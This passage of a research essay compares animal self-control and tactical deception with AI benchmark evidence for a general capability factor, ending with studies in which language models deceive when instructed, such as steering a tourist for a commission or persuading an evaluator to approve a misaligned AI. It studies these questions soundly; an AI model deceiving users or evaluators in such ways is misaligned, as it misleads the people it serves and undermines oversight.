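Research on children gives another reason for caution. Early studies found that children who waited for a second marshmallow did better later in life. According to Miller and colleagues, a later study with a more representative sample found no link between waiting and teenage behaviour after accounting for family background and parents' education. The link between patience and other abilities is probably real, because it has now appeared in chimpanzees, jays and cuttlefish, and laboratory animals have more uniform upbringings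 than children, but its cause is still unknown.

### Patience, planning and food

Feeding habits explain some of the differences in patience. Brucks and colleagues cite research which found that diet best explained the difference in self-control between common marmosets, which eat tree gum, and cotton-top tamarins, which eat insects. Gum oozes slowly and insects escape, so it would make sense for the two monkeys to differ in their willingness to wait. Jays and ravens have to leave food uneaten to store it. The pattern is less clear in parrots. African greys and blue-headed macaws both eat many kinds of seeds and nuts, yet greys waited more than twice as long on average. Greys live in large flocks whose members come and go, while the macaws live mainly in small family groups, so social life may matter too.

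Whatever the reason patience evolves, patient animals can do other things more easily. The ravens, for example, passed up a treat to save a tool. Some deception requires restraint too. Miller and colleagues describe a female chimpanzee who knew where food was hidden and learned not to go to it when a dominant male could take it from her. Jays and ravens sometimes wait until a rival is out of sight before they hide food.

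Self-control is therefore best seen as a precondition for planning or deceiving when there is something tempting to resist. It isn't always needed, since some of the ravens' planning tests offered no treat. Nor is it sufficient, since cuttlefish can wait but have not clearly shown that they plan. This makes self-control part of the bundle, but because planning can depend on it, finding the two together is weaker evidence of a general intelligence than finding two abilities that don't depend on each other. The case for including motor inhibition is much weaker. Coyotes scored 95 per cent on the cylinder task and African greys 34, but this doesn't show that coyotes are better planners.

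## Does deception come from intelligence or from having something to gain?

Some deception takes restraint, as when a jay waits for a rival to leave before hiding food, but a lot of deception in nature takes hardly any thought. Scientific American's *Deception in the Animal Kingdom* describes an Australian spider that hunts moths with a ball of sticky silk on a thread. The ball smells like a female moth, and males looking for a mate get stuck to it. Fruit fly mothers seal their eggs with a substance that keeps the smell in, so cannibalistic larvae don't find them. Natural selection can produce tricks like these without the animal working anything out.

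Neither trick counts as tactical deception, because the spider and the fly mislead through chemistry. Whiten and Byrne (1988) explain in *Tactical deception in primates* that they introduced the term to separate flexible tricks from fixed ones. In one of their examples, a baboon fleeing an attacker suddenly stopped and stared at the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator or a neighbouring group. The attacker stopped to look too and never resumed the chase, although there was nothing to see.

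Animals with tiny brains also mislead others. Spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders by making false vibrations on their webs, according to *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* (Moser, Buckner and colleagues, 2023). A spider relies on such vibrations to detect prey, mates and rivals, so it can't easily ignore them.

### Crying wolf

The fork-tailed drongo, a bird of the Kalahari Desert, gets 23 per cent of its food by theft. It follows meerkats and pied babblers (another bird), and when it sees a predator, it gives an alarm call that sends them running for cover. But when one of them has found something large to eat, the drongo may give the call even though there is no predator, then take the food the frightened animal leaves behind.

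In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower and colleagues (2014) investigated how drongos keep up this deception. Each drongo has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, many of them copied from other species. The researchers gave food to 22 babblers and played them three false alarms, 20 minutes apart. When all three calls were the same, the babblers' reactions became shorter. When the third call was different, they reacted for as long as before.

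Wild drongos take advantage of this. When they tried to rob the same target again, they changed their call about 74 per cent of the time. They were more likely to change it if the last attempt had failed, and changing it after a failure made the next theft more likely to succeed.

These false alarms fit the definition of tactical deception, and some researchers regard such flexibility as a sign of theory of mind. But a drongo could do all of this by following the single rule of trying another call when the last one didn't work. Flower and colleagues warn that different mechanisms may produce similar behaviour in different species.

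Tufted capuchin monkeys give false predator alarms to members of their own group. Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, put pieces of banana on small platforms in the trees for a group of about 25 in Argentina. Akst (2009), in *Can monkeys mislead?*, reports that the monkeys gave false alarms at ten times the natural rate. All but one of the callers were low-ranking, and most were within two metres of a platform. The calls made at least one nearby monkey flee 40 per cent of the time, which let the caller eat more freely.

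Wheeler pointed out a simpler explanation for these calls than calculated deception. Capuchins seem to give them whenever they are under stress, and competing with a dominant monkey for food is stressful. If a call happens to clear the platform of other monkeys, the caller may learn that calling brings food without understanding that the others believe there is a predator. Kean, Tiddi and colleagues (2017) write in *Feeling anxious?* that there is a lack of evidence that behaviour like this requires complex cognition.

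### The chimpanzee's ambush

The behavior of Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo who threw concrete at visitors, is harder to explain this way. He had been collecting stones since 1997, often hours before he threw them. He might have been preparing for something that happened every day in the season. In 2010, Osvath and Karvonen saw him do something new.

On the second day of visitors that year, Santino twice made an aggressive display, and both times the guide moved the group back. After they left, he fetched a melon-sized heap of hay from the indoor enclosure, put it eight metres from where the visitors stood, and placed projectiles underneath. When the group returned an hour later, he was sitting beside the hay, and he threw without warning. Neither the researchers nor the zookeepers had known him to hide projectiles before.

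Over the season, observers recovered 46 projectiles from the island, 35 of which were under hay, behind logs or behind a rock. Santino never displayed before throwing from a hiding place, but he displayed before seven of eight throws or attempted throws with projectiles in plain view. As far as observers saw, he hid projectiles only after a group of visitors had come and gone.

Osvath and Karvonen think the chimpanzee combined memories to imagine a visit that had not happened yet. They don't think this proves theory of mind, because understanding people's line of gaze would have been enough. Simple learning explains his behavior less well than it explains that of drongos. He may have learned to hold back his display because approaching calmly the day before had let him throw at close range. But no earlier reward can explain the first heap of hay, unless he put it there for some other reason.

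If Santino planned this ambush, it suggests that intelligence lets an animal invent a new way to deceive when its old methods fail. But Santino also had a reason to invent one, since on both days he began with an open display and turned to deception only after the visitors had backed away.

### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

Some primatologists have argued that deception helped drive the evolution of intelligence. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with social life, including outwitting their companions and avoiding being outwitted. As some individuals became better at deceiving, selection would have favoured those who were better at detecting deception, which in turn would have favoured subtler deceivers.

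If deception comes from intelligence, primates with a larger neocortex should deceive more. Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, tested this with field records of deception in 18 species from all the major branches of the primates (Zimmer, 2004, *Machiavellian Monkeys*). After they adjusted for how much observers had studied each species, neocortex volume predicted the rate of deception well. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor the size of the social group had a significant effect.

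The result for the rest of the brain suggests that species don't deceive more merely because their brains are larger overall. The result for group size is less informative. With 18 species, an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so the comparison would usually miss a correlation as weak as the 0.30 that Reader and colleagues later found.

*Monkeying around* (2004), a University of St Andrews press release about the research, reported that primates with larger brains are "more able to use deception". But field records mainly reflect how often a species tends to deceive, and a species might deceive rarely because it can't or because it has little to gain.

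The direction of cause is also uncertain. Byrne and Corp suggest that deception depends on learning quickly and knowing a lot about one's companions, and that the neocortex limits both. If so, deception would be more common in species with a large neocortex even if the neocortex had grown for another reason, such as finding food.

### Cheats among cooperators

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, started from what a deceiver stands to gain. In their model, animals meet in pairs, and each can either help the other or refuse. Helping costs the helper c and gives the partner a benefit b. Each animal follows one of three strategies:

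- Conditional cooperators help partners who help others, and try not to help those who don't.
- Honest defectors never help and don't hide it.
- Tactical deceivers never help either, but they try to conceal this, for example by cheating only when nobody is watching.

Conditional cooperators make mistakes. They help an honest defector in a proportion s of their meetings, because they don't yet know the partner or have misjudged it. Deceivers have an additional advantage. With probability q, a cooperator fails to recognise a deceiver as a cheat and helps it. In the remaining cases, the cooperator still helps by mistake in a proportion s. So a deceiver gets help from cooperators in this proportion of meetings:

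q + (1 − q)s = q + s − qs

Deceiving also has a cost, d, which might be the time spent waiting for others to look away. In a population made up almost entirely of conditional cooperators, each cooperator earns b − c per meeting. A lone deceiver earns b(q + s − qs) − d. It therefore does better than the cooperators if:

b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c

If b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, cooperators get a payoff of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and honest defectors get 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Deceivers who go unrecognised 80 per cent of the time (q = 0.8) get help in 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.84 of their meetings, which gives them 1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26 before subtracting any loss from the deception itself. They do better than cooperators if that loss is less than 0.26. If q is only 0.5, deceivers get help in 0.6 of their meetings, which gives them at most 0.9, less than cooperators get. With these values of b, c and s, deceivers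 can do better than cooperators only if they go unrecognised more than about 58 per cent of the time.

In this model, a cleverer deceiver might be harder to recognise, which raises q, or might deceive with less effort, which lowers d. But a cleverer victim would lower q, so if a whole species becomes more intelligent, these changes could cancel out, and deception might become subtler without becoming more common.

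Incentives affect deception more directly than intelligence does. In the model, deceivers gain only from conditional cooperators, because nobody else ever helps them. Among honest defectors, even a perfect deceiver gains nothing and is worse off for deceiving.

### Why deception has to stay fairly rare

If q never changes, deception can't last in the model. Deceivers can spread among cooperators only when deception benefits them, and they then spread until there are no cooperators left to fool. At that point deceivers lose d and gain nothing, so honest defectors, who don't lose d, do better, and everyone ends up refusing to help.

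Deceivers and cooperators can coexist if deception works less well as it becomes more common, as it would if cooperators learned from being cheated. McNally and Jackson modelled this simply, by setting q equal to the share of the population that does not deceive. The first deceiver then fools almost everyone and earns nearly b − d, which is more than a cooperator's b − c if d is less than c. Once deceivers are common, cooperators recognise most of them and can earn more than deceivers do if d is greater than cs.

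With the same values of b, c and s as before and a deception cost of 0.2, the population settles at about 68 per cent cooperators and 32 per cent deceivers. If the deception cost rises to 0.3, the share of deceivers falls to about 19 per cent. Deceivers become more common when the cost of helping rises relative to its benefit. But if they become too common, honest defectors can take over and cooperation collapses.

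Real animals do become harder to fool, though in different ways. Babblers pay less attention to a false alarm they have heard repeatedly. Siberian jays sometimes intrude on a neighbour's territory and give false warnings to get at food, and jays respond to a warning according to who is calling. In *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021), breeding jays that heard recorded warnings fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger.

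Capuchins seem to judge an alarm call by the situation, and are more likely to ignore one when the group is competing for food. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, found hardly any acoustic difference between true and false alarms. When they played both kinds to monkeys that were not competing for food, the monkeys reacted to both equally often. So the monkeys probably weren't telling false alarms from true ones by sound. It is less clear whether they distrust alarms when competing for food or just pay less attention to all calls then.

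This kind of resistance isn't universal. In *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found evidence that this species gives false alarms too. But the monkeys responded to alarms more often when competition was high, and the researchers found no direct evidence of a defence against deception.

Alarm calls are unusually easy to abuse because ignoring a real one can be fatal. If ignoring a real alarm does an animal 100 times as much harm as fleeing from a false one, the animal should flee as long as more than about one alarm in 100 is real. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* gives the example of babblers, which lose food to drongos' false alarms but are safer for heeding the true ones. A deceiver can therefore lie more often when its honest signals are very valuable to its victims.

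### Testing the idea on 24 primates

McNally and Jackson reasoned that each new way of cooperating gives cheats another opportunity, so species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more often. They scored 24 primate species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. They then tested whether this score predicted reports of tactical deception, after adjusting for neocortex size, the amount of research on each species and shared ancestry.

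They ran the analysis once with records from free-ranging animals only and once with captive animals included. They measured the neocortex both by its size relative to the rest of the brain (the neocortex ratio) and by its volume. The table gives the estimated effects on the logarithm of the deception score. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

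| Animals | Neocortex measure | Effect of cooperativeness | Effect of neocortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-ranging | Ratio | 0.96 (p = 0.010) | 0.83 (p = 0.20) |
| All | Ratio | 0.72 (p = 0.005) | −0.04 (p = 0.93) |
| Free-ranging | Volume | 0.97 (p = 0.013) | 0.34 (p = 0.64) |
| All | Volume | 0.69 (p = 0.007) | 0.32 (p = 0.51) |

Cooperativeness predicted deception in all four analyses, and neocortex ratio predicted it in none. If the logarithms are natural, an effect of 0.96 means that each additional form of cooperation multiplies the deception score (the number of reports plus one) by about 2.6. The two columns of effects aren't directly comparable because the cooperation score and neocortex ratio are measured in different units.

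The lack of a significant effect also doesn't show that the neocortex has none. In the first analysis, the data are compatible with a neocortex ratio effect from about −0.5 to 2.1, which includes both no effect and a large one. Adding captive animals narrows the range to about −0.9 to 0.9, which is somewhat better evidence against a large effect.

### How much does this count against intelligence?

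The records are the weakest part of both comparisons. Deception in primate groups is rare and subtle, so any one researcher sees only a few cases. For their first collection, Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists. To start with a broad set, they kept all 75 records submitted as possible examples, including some they considered doubtful. They also asked whether chimpanzees are really special or whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists who are keen to find cleverness.

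McNally and Jackson used a later collection by Byrne and Whiten, added more recent reports, and got similar results without the additions. But they describe their comparison as initial support rather than an authoritative test, since almost all the records are anecdotes. A researcher who spends years watching coalitions form and break up may also have more chances to notice deception, which could link cooperation and deception in the records even if cooperative species deceive no more than others. Adjusting for the number of papers on each species helps, but it can't correct for what the researchers were looking at.

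The cooperation score is also crude. A species gets the same point for sharing food whether it does so daily or rarely, and unreported behaviours count as absent.

Concluding that cooperation matters and brains don't has a more basic problem. A large neocortex may allow a species to cooperate in more ways, and that cooperation may create opportunities to deceive. Brain size would then affect deception through cooperation, and adjusting for cooperativeness would hide some or all of the effect. Similarly, a study that compared only people with the same job could miss much of the effect of education on income, because education helps people get better-paid jobs. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know whether brain size or cooperation changed first as primates evolved, and a comparison of living species can't easily show that.

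The two comparisons contradict each other less sharply than they seem to. They used different numbers of species and different statistical adjustments, so the neocortex might have lost its predictive power for reasons other than the inclusion of cooperativeness. Analysing the same 24 species with and without the cooperation score would help. The neocortex is also only a rough measure of intelligence. Deception still loads on the general factor that Reader and colleagues found in primates, even after correction for shared ancestry.

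Deception can also bring gains outside cooperation. Shrikes, which are fairly solitary birds, imitate the calls of smaller birds to lure them within reach. Moser and colleagues searched ethnographic texts on 326 societies and found that people in 145 of them used mimicry or lures to catch animals. Chukchi hunters in Siberia, for example, wore sealskin hats and scratched the ice with seal claws as they crept up on seals. McNally and Jackson accept that deception can also be useful in mating and fighting, and argue only that cooperation adds to the rewards.

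### Different incentives for the same brain

A better way to isolate the effect of incentives is to change what the same animals can gain, as Wheeler's capuchin experiment did. The monkeys gave more false alarms when the bananas were on one or two platforms, where a few individuals could monopolise them, than when they were spread over three or more. The total amount of food made no difference. Because the same group was tested in each condition, differences in intelligence can't explain the result. Even if stress was the immediate cause of the calls, competition for food brought them on.

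Dogs also adjust to their incentives. In an experiment by Marianne Heberlein and colleagues, described in Scientific American, dogs could lead one of two women to a favourite food, a less attractive food or a place with no food. One woman shared what she found and the other kept it. By the second day, the dogs were leading the selfish woman to their favourite food less often, and they held back from searching for it in front of her. The dogs needed some intelligence to learn which woman was which, but they did not have the same reason to mislead the woman who shared.

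These experiments are stronger evidence about incentives than any comparison of species, because the experimenters controlled what the animals stood to gain. There is no equally good evidence about intelligence. The best evidence that it matters is that the more inventive deceptions come from animals that do well on other tests. *Portia* spiders have been producing false vibrations for many generations, whereas Santino apparently came up with a new kind of ambush within two days. Primates with a larger neocortex also tend to deceive more often, though this correlation doesn't show whether they have more ways of deceiving.

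Most plausibly, intelligence gives an animal more ways to deceive, and incentives affect how often it uses them. The dominant capuchins could presumably have given false alarms as well as the others, but they almost never did, because they could simply take the bananas. The effects of intelligence and incentives can be hard to separate, since a clever animal may also notice more opportunities to gain. Still, we can't predict how often an animal will deceive from how intelligent it is, and the same may be true of an AI model.

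## Do AI capabilities rise together?

Whether deception comes with competence depends partly on whether competence is a single ability. An AI model that writes good code might also be good at mathematics and planning, or only at code. Researchers measure such skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. They can give hundreds of models exactly the same problems, which makes their job easier than a primatologist's.

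### One large factor

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. (Epoch AI's description of its method swaps the last two figures, but the gap is small either way.) So a model that ranks highly on one kind of test usually ranks highly on others too. The individual correlations are rough, since Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks.

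Epoch AI also combines 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index like this loses little information if the benchmarks rank models in mostly the same order.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. It had complete scores for 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low effort. Among these, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79. Both studies took their scores from the same independent tester, Artificial Analysis,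 so the second only partly confirms the first.

These figures are at least as high as the 65 per cent that one factor explained in the field reports on primates. But unlike the primate reports, these benchmarks don't include deception, so they can show that competence is general but not that deception is part of it.

### How many factors are there?

Some researchers have found more than one factor. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues tested 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that there were three. According to Zhu, a 2026 analysis by Maimon and colleagues found eight, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

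Part of the disagreement is about how to count factors. A strict rule keeps a factor only if it is larger than those found in random data of the same shape. Zhu found only one factor by that rule, and the benchmarks of paid work did not form a second one. Looser rules keep more factors, and with only 96 configurations the strict rule could easily miss a small one.

Zhu therefore hid one of the four work benchmarks and predicted its scores from the eleven other benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation, and a prediction based on three factors accounted for about 81 per cent. This small improvement reversed under a different family of prediction methods, though those methods predicted less well overall. One number seems to capture most, but not quite all, of what distinguishes these models.

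Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used far more models (4,395) and 19 sets of reasoning problems. An ordinary analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the problem sets shared. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that it is mostly a stand-in for size. Kearns suspects the same of one of Burnell and colleagues' three factors. An analysis that took size into account, and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows, found three smaller factors instead, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

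This split is weaker evidence against a general factor than it seems. When Kearns kept the S-shaped curve but left size out, the split was almost identical, so the curve probably caused it. All three smaller factors also rose with size.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor has started to break up. On four benchmarks, the main dimension accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the next six months, and 64 per cent among later ones. The last period began when models that reason at length before answering arrived. This reasoning may have made some models much better at hard mathematics without improving their general knowledge as much.

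But the three percentages come from eight, seven and four models. If four models got random scores on four tests, the main dimension would typically account for about 60 per cent, so 64 per cent is very weak evidence that capabilities rise together. Krakauer acknowledges that there is too little data to confirm a second factor.

Krakauer also reports that once the main dimension is removed from five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging -0.24. Removing a dimension that all five tests share about equally forces what is left to cancel out, which produces an average of about -0.25 on its own. The negative average therefore doesn't by itself indicate a trade-off between different kinds of skill.

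### What a shared trend can do

Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, and this alone can make any two benchmarks correlate. In the invented example below, four models come out each year and take a mathematics test and a coding test. Both columns list the models in the same order, so the first model of 2024 scored 20 on each test.

| Year | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20, 20, 30, 30 | 20, 30, 20, 30 |
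| 2025 | 50, 50, 60, 60 | 50, 60, 50, 60 |
| 2026 | 80, 80, 90, 90 | 80, 90, 80, 90 |

The two tests correlate at 0.96 across all 12 models, but the correlation within any one year is exactly zero. Of the two 2026 models that are better at mathematics, one is good at coding and the other isn't, so their mathematics scores wouldn't help a buyer choose between them for coding.

Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the newer model would outscore the older one on nearly any test.

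In real data, much of the correlation remains after adjusting for date or size. Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the main dimension's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of that fall is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, but there was still one factor under the strict rule. Kearns adjusted for size instead of date, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

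These adjustments can also remove too much. As Zhu points out, newer models have better training data and methods, so the trend includes real improvement. If developers have spent years improving one general ability, subtracting the trend removes much of that ability from the scores.

The adjusted figure is the relevant one for comparing two models released this month. For forecasting next year's models, the trend also matters, because capabilities that have advanced together for years may continue to do so. The forecast is risky if each capability is improving for a separate reason, since one could stop improving while the others continue.

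### Related models and practised tests

Models from one developer resemble related species because they tend to share training data and methods, and developers often make a new model by modifying an old one. Zhu partly allowed for this by checking the results with one entry for each underlying model, which reduced the 96 configurations to 89. A full equivalent of the biologists' phylogenetic correction would also have to adjust for shared developers and data.

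Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives an example of a family resemblance. The main component in its data accounted for about half of the variation and had positive weights on the benchmarks. A smaller second component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored highly on this second component were good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

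This component may therefore describe the priorities of two companies rather than a conflict between the abilities. Later models support that reading. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics test on which the Claude models had been relatively weak, and record results in using computers and web browsers. A model can evidently be good at both agentic tasks and mathematics when its developer works on both.

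Developers also train their models for the tests, which has no real equivalent in research on animals in the wild. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how this may have affected the foundation's own puzzles, in which a model has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The model receives each grid as numbers that stand for colours. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour names in its reasoning, although it had been given neither the colour code nor the name of the test, so its training data probably included many such puzzles. A developer can also have a model generate millions of new puzzles and train it on the solutions. If every developer trains its models for every popular benchmark, all the scores will rise together even if no general ability has improved.

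Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve them all. These two worlds are close to the shared-process and shared-pressure explanations for animals. As with animals, the scores look much the same in both.

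There is some evidence for both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. Early language models, trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks, which fits the deep world. More recently, developers have spent heavily on training material for particular industries. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that general improvement isn't enough, though training on one industry's tasks might also help with others.

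Overlap between the tests could also produce a general factor. A mathematics test and a science test both require a model to read the question and follow instructions about how to answer. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (a 2026 paper on what benchmarks measure) recommends checking that a test of reasoning does not correlate with abilities that theory treats as distinct, such as social intelligence. But if social intelligence and reasoning rise together in AI models, a good reasoning test would fail this check.

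### A test that was hard to practise for

Epoch AI suggests checking whether models that are good at other things are also good at an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is fairly close to such a benchmark. It consists of small games on a grid of coloured squares, with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the foundation keeps many of the games private. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people.

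When the test came out, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Many of these models were already very good at coding and mathematics, so any general ability behind those skills had not yet carried over to the games.

The gap continued for several months. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise in July that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark after solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks. OpenAI then let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense its record of a long game. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

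So part of the apparent lack of ability came from the test conditions, as it did for the great tits that had never encountered clear plastic. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two set-ups. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up uses the developer's features for keeping and condensing earlier reasoning. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in the adapted one. At its highest effort in the adapted set-up, it needed fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96 per cent of levels. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent in the standard set-up by November. By then it had also reached 100 per cent in the adapted one.

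Some other models released that autumn were still far behind. The table shows some of the scores from ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are the older tests, which use static puzzles.

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
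| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score nearly the same on the older tests but 70 points apart on the newer one. Some of these results come from the adapted set-up, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap. Differences in training may also explain part of it, if one developer trained its model on interactive games and the other concentrated on static puzzles.

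Despite such cases, the rankings agree well. ARC Prize lists 15 models released from September to mid-November 2026 with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and their rankings on the two tests correlate at 0.90. Release date is unlikely to explain this, because the models all came out within eleven weeks. Model size might explain it, since the list includes both small, cheap models and the largest ones. The two tests also come from the same organisation and use coloured grids, so their rankings should correlate more strongly than those of most pairs of tests.

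Models' rankings on different tests can be highly correlated even when their scores vary widely from test to test, because rankings don't measure how hard each test is. One pupil may be better than another at both spelling and calculus, yet both may learn to spell years before either can do calculus. Similarly, a forecaster could not use a strong general factor in AI to tell when a particular capability will arrive.

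### From puzzles to paid work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to a test of ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. About a year later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

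Scores on the index and ARC-AGI-3 both rose steeply in 2026, as we should expect if capabilities advance together, but they rose at different rates and not equally in every model. Anthropic reports that GPT-6 Astra scores about 21 per cent on the index, half the score of Claude Fable 5.2, while ARC Prize lists the two models within about two points of each other on ARC-AGI-3. Both are so close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 that its puzzles no longer separate them, so a forecaster who knew only those scores would have missed the twofold difference in their ability to do the paid freelance projects in the index.

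### Did abilities arrive in the same order as in animals?

Animals could see, move and keep track of objects for hundreds of millions of years before any of them had language or mathematics. AI developed in something closer to the opposite order. Language models learned to write fluently from text alone, with no body to control. GPT-5.6 Sol solved open problems in mathematics while it was failing at games that require little knowledge beyond the fact that objects persist, move and collide. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed a similar reversal in the 1980s, when computers could play draughts well but could not match a one-year-old's perception and movement.

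Haznitrama and colleagues found the same reversal within a single task. Players look for tokens hidden in boxes and try not to reopen a box they know is empty. The researchers gave ten models a full record of earlier moves, so the models had nothing to memorise. Several still scored close to zero on the hard version when the boxes appeared only as pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words. The 11 human players did about equally well with pictures and with text. Their main problem was remembering what they had already opened, and they made almost no mistakes when they could see the full record.

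The ARC Prize Foundation explains the order in which AI capabilities arrive by arguing that models which reason at length can master a field if they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check their answers. Mathematics and coding provide both, because there is a great deal of text about them and a computer can check many of the solutions. What is easy for a learner depends on what it starts with and what it gets to practise. A crow learning to use a stick relies on its inherited eyes, beak and inclination to handle sticks, not on text.

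AI models do seem to gain abilities in a somewhat regular order. In Kearns' analysis, the three smaller factors began to rise at different model sizes. Counting objects and judging the tone of a review improved first. Multi-step logic and recognising sarcasm came later, and keeping track of objects as they change hands came last, mostly in the largest models. Kearns compared models of different sizes rather than following models as developers improved them, and named the abilities only after seeing which problems went together. It is therefore uncertain whether newer kinds of model follow the same sequence.

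AI has not gained the abilities in the bundle in roughly the order seen in animals, which suggests that they don't have to appear in a set order. The same abilities could still end up together in the most capable models, but the order in animals is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do next. Young ravens can track hidden objects months before they start hiding food behind barriers, whereas an AI model might learn to mislead people in writing while it still loses track of which boxes it has opened.

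## Do more capable AI models deceive more?

The benchmarks behind the general factor in AI don't measure deception, so researchers must test separately whether deception rises with general competence. Some test a model's ability to deceive by instructing it to do so, and others test its propensity by giving it only the opportunity. Models have clearly become better at deceiving as their general capabilities have improved, but the evidence on propensity is much more mixed.

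### Deceiving on request

In 2023, AI ethics researcher Thilo Hagendorff found that OpenAI's GPT-4 could carry out deception tasks that earlier models had failed. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that the prompt described the situation, including what another character knew, and gave the model an aim it could achieve only by misleading that character. Hagendorff's result shows that newer models could deceive when the task called for it, but not that they would do so unasked.

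By 2025, leading models scored close to the maximum on some tests of this kind. Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, had four models play two games against other models. In one, the model advised a tourist who wanted an authentic restaurant, but it would earn a 20 per cent commission for recommending a commercialised one. In the other, it played an AI system whose aims conflicted with human values, and it had to persuade an evaluator to approve it.

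When Pham told the models to deceive, most of them succeeded almost every time. GPT-4o did less well in some versions of the restaurant game, as did Llama 3.3 against the evaluator. But these two models also played all the victims, so the high scores may partly reflect how easy they are to fool.

More capable models also deceived more effectively in an experiment by O'Gara, mentioned in Taylor and Bergen's *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025). The models played a game like Mafia, in which players try to find the killer among them.

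It would be surprising if they weren't, given what deception requires. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, sort the necessary abilities into three groups:

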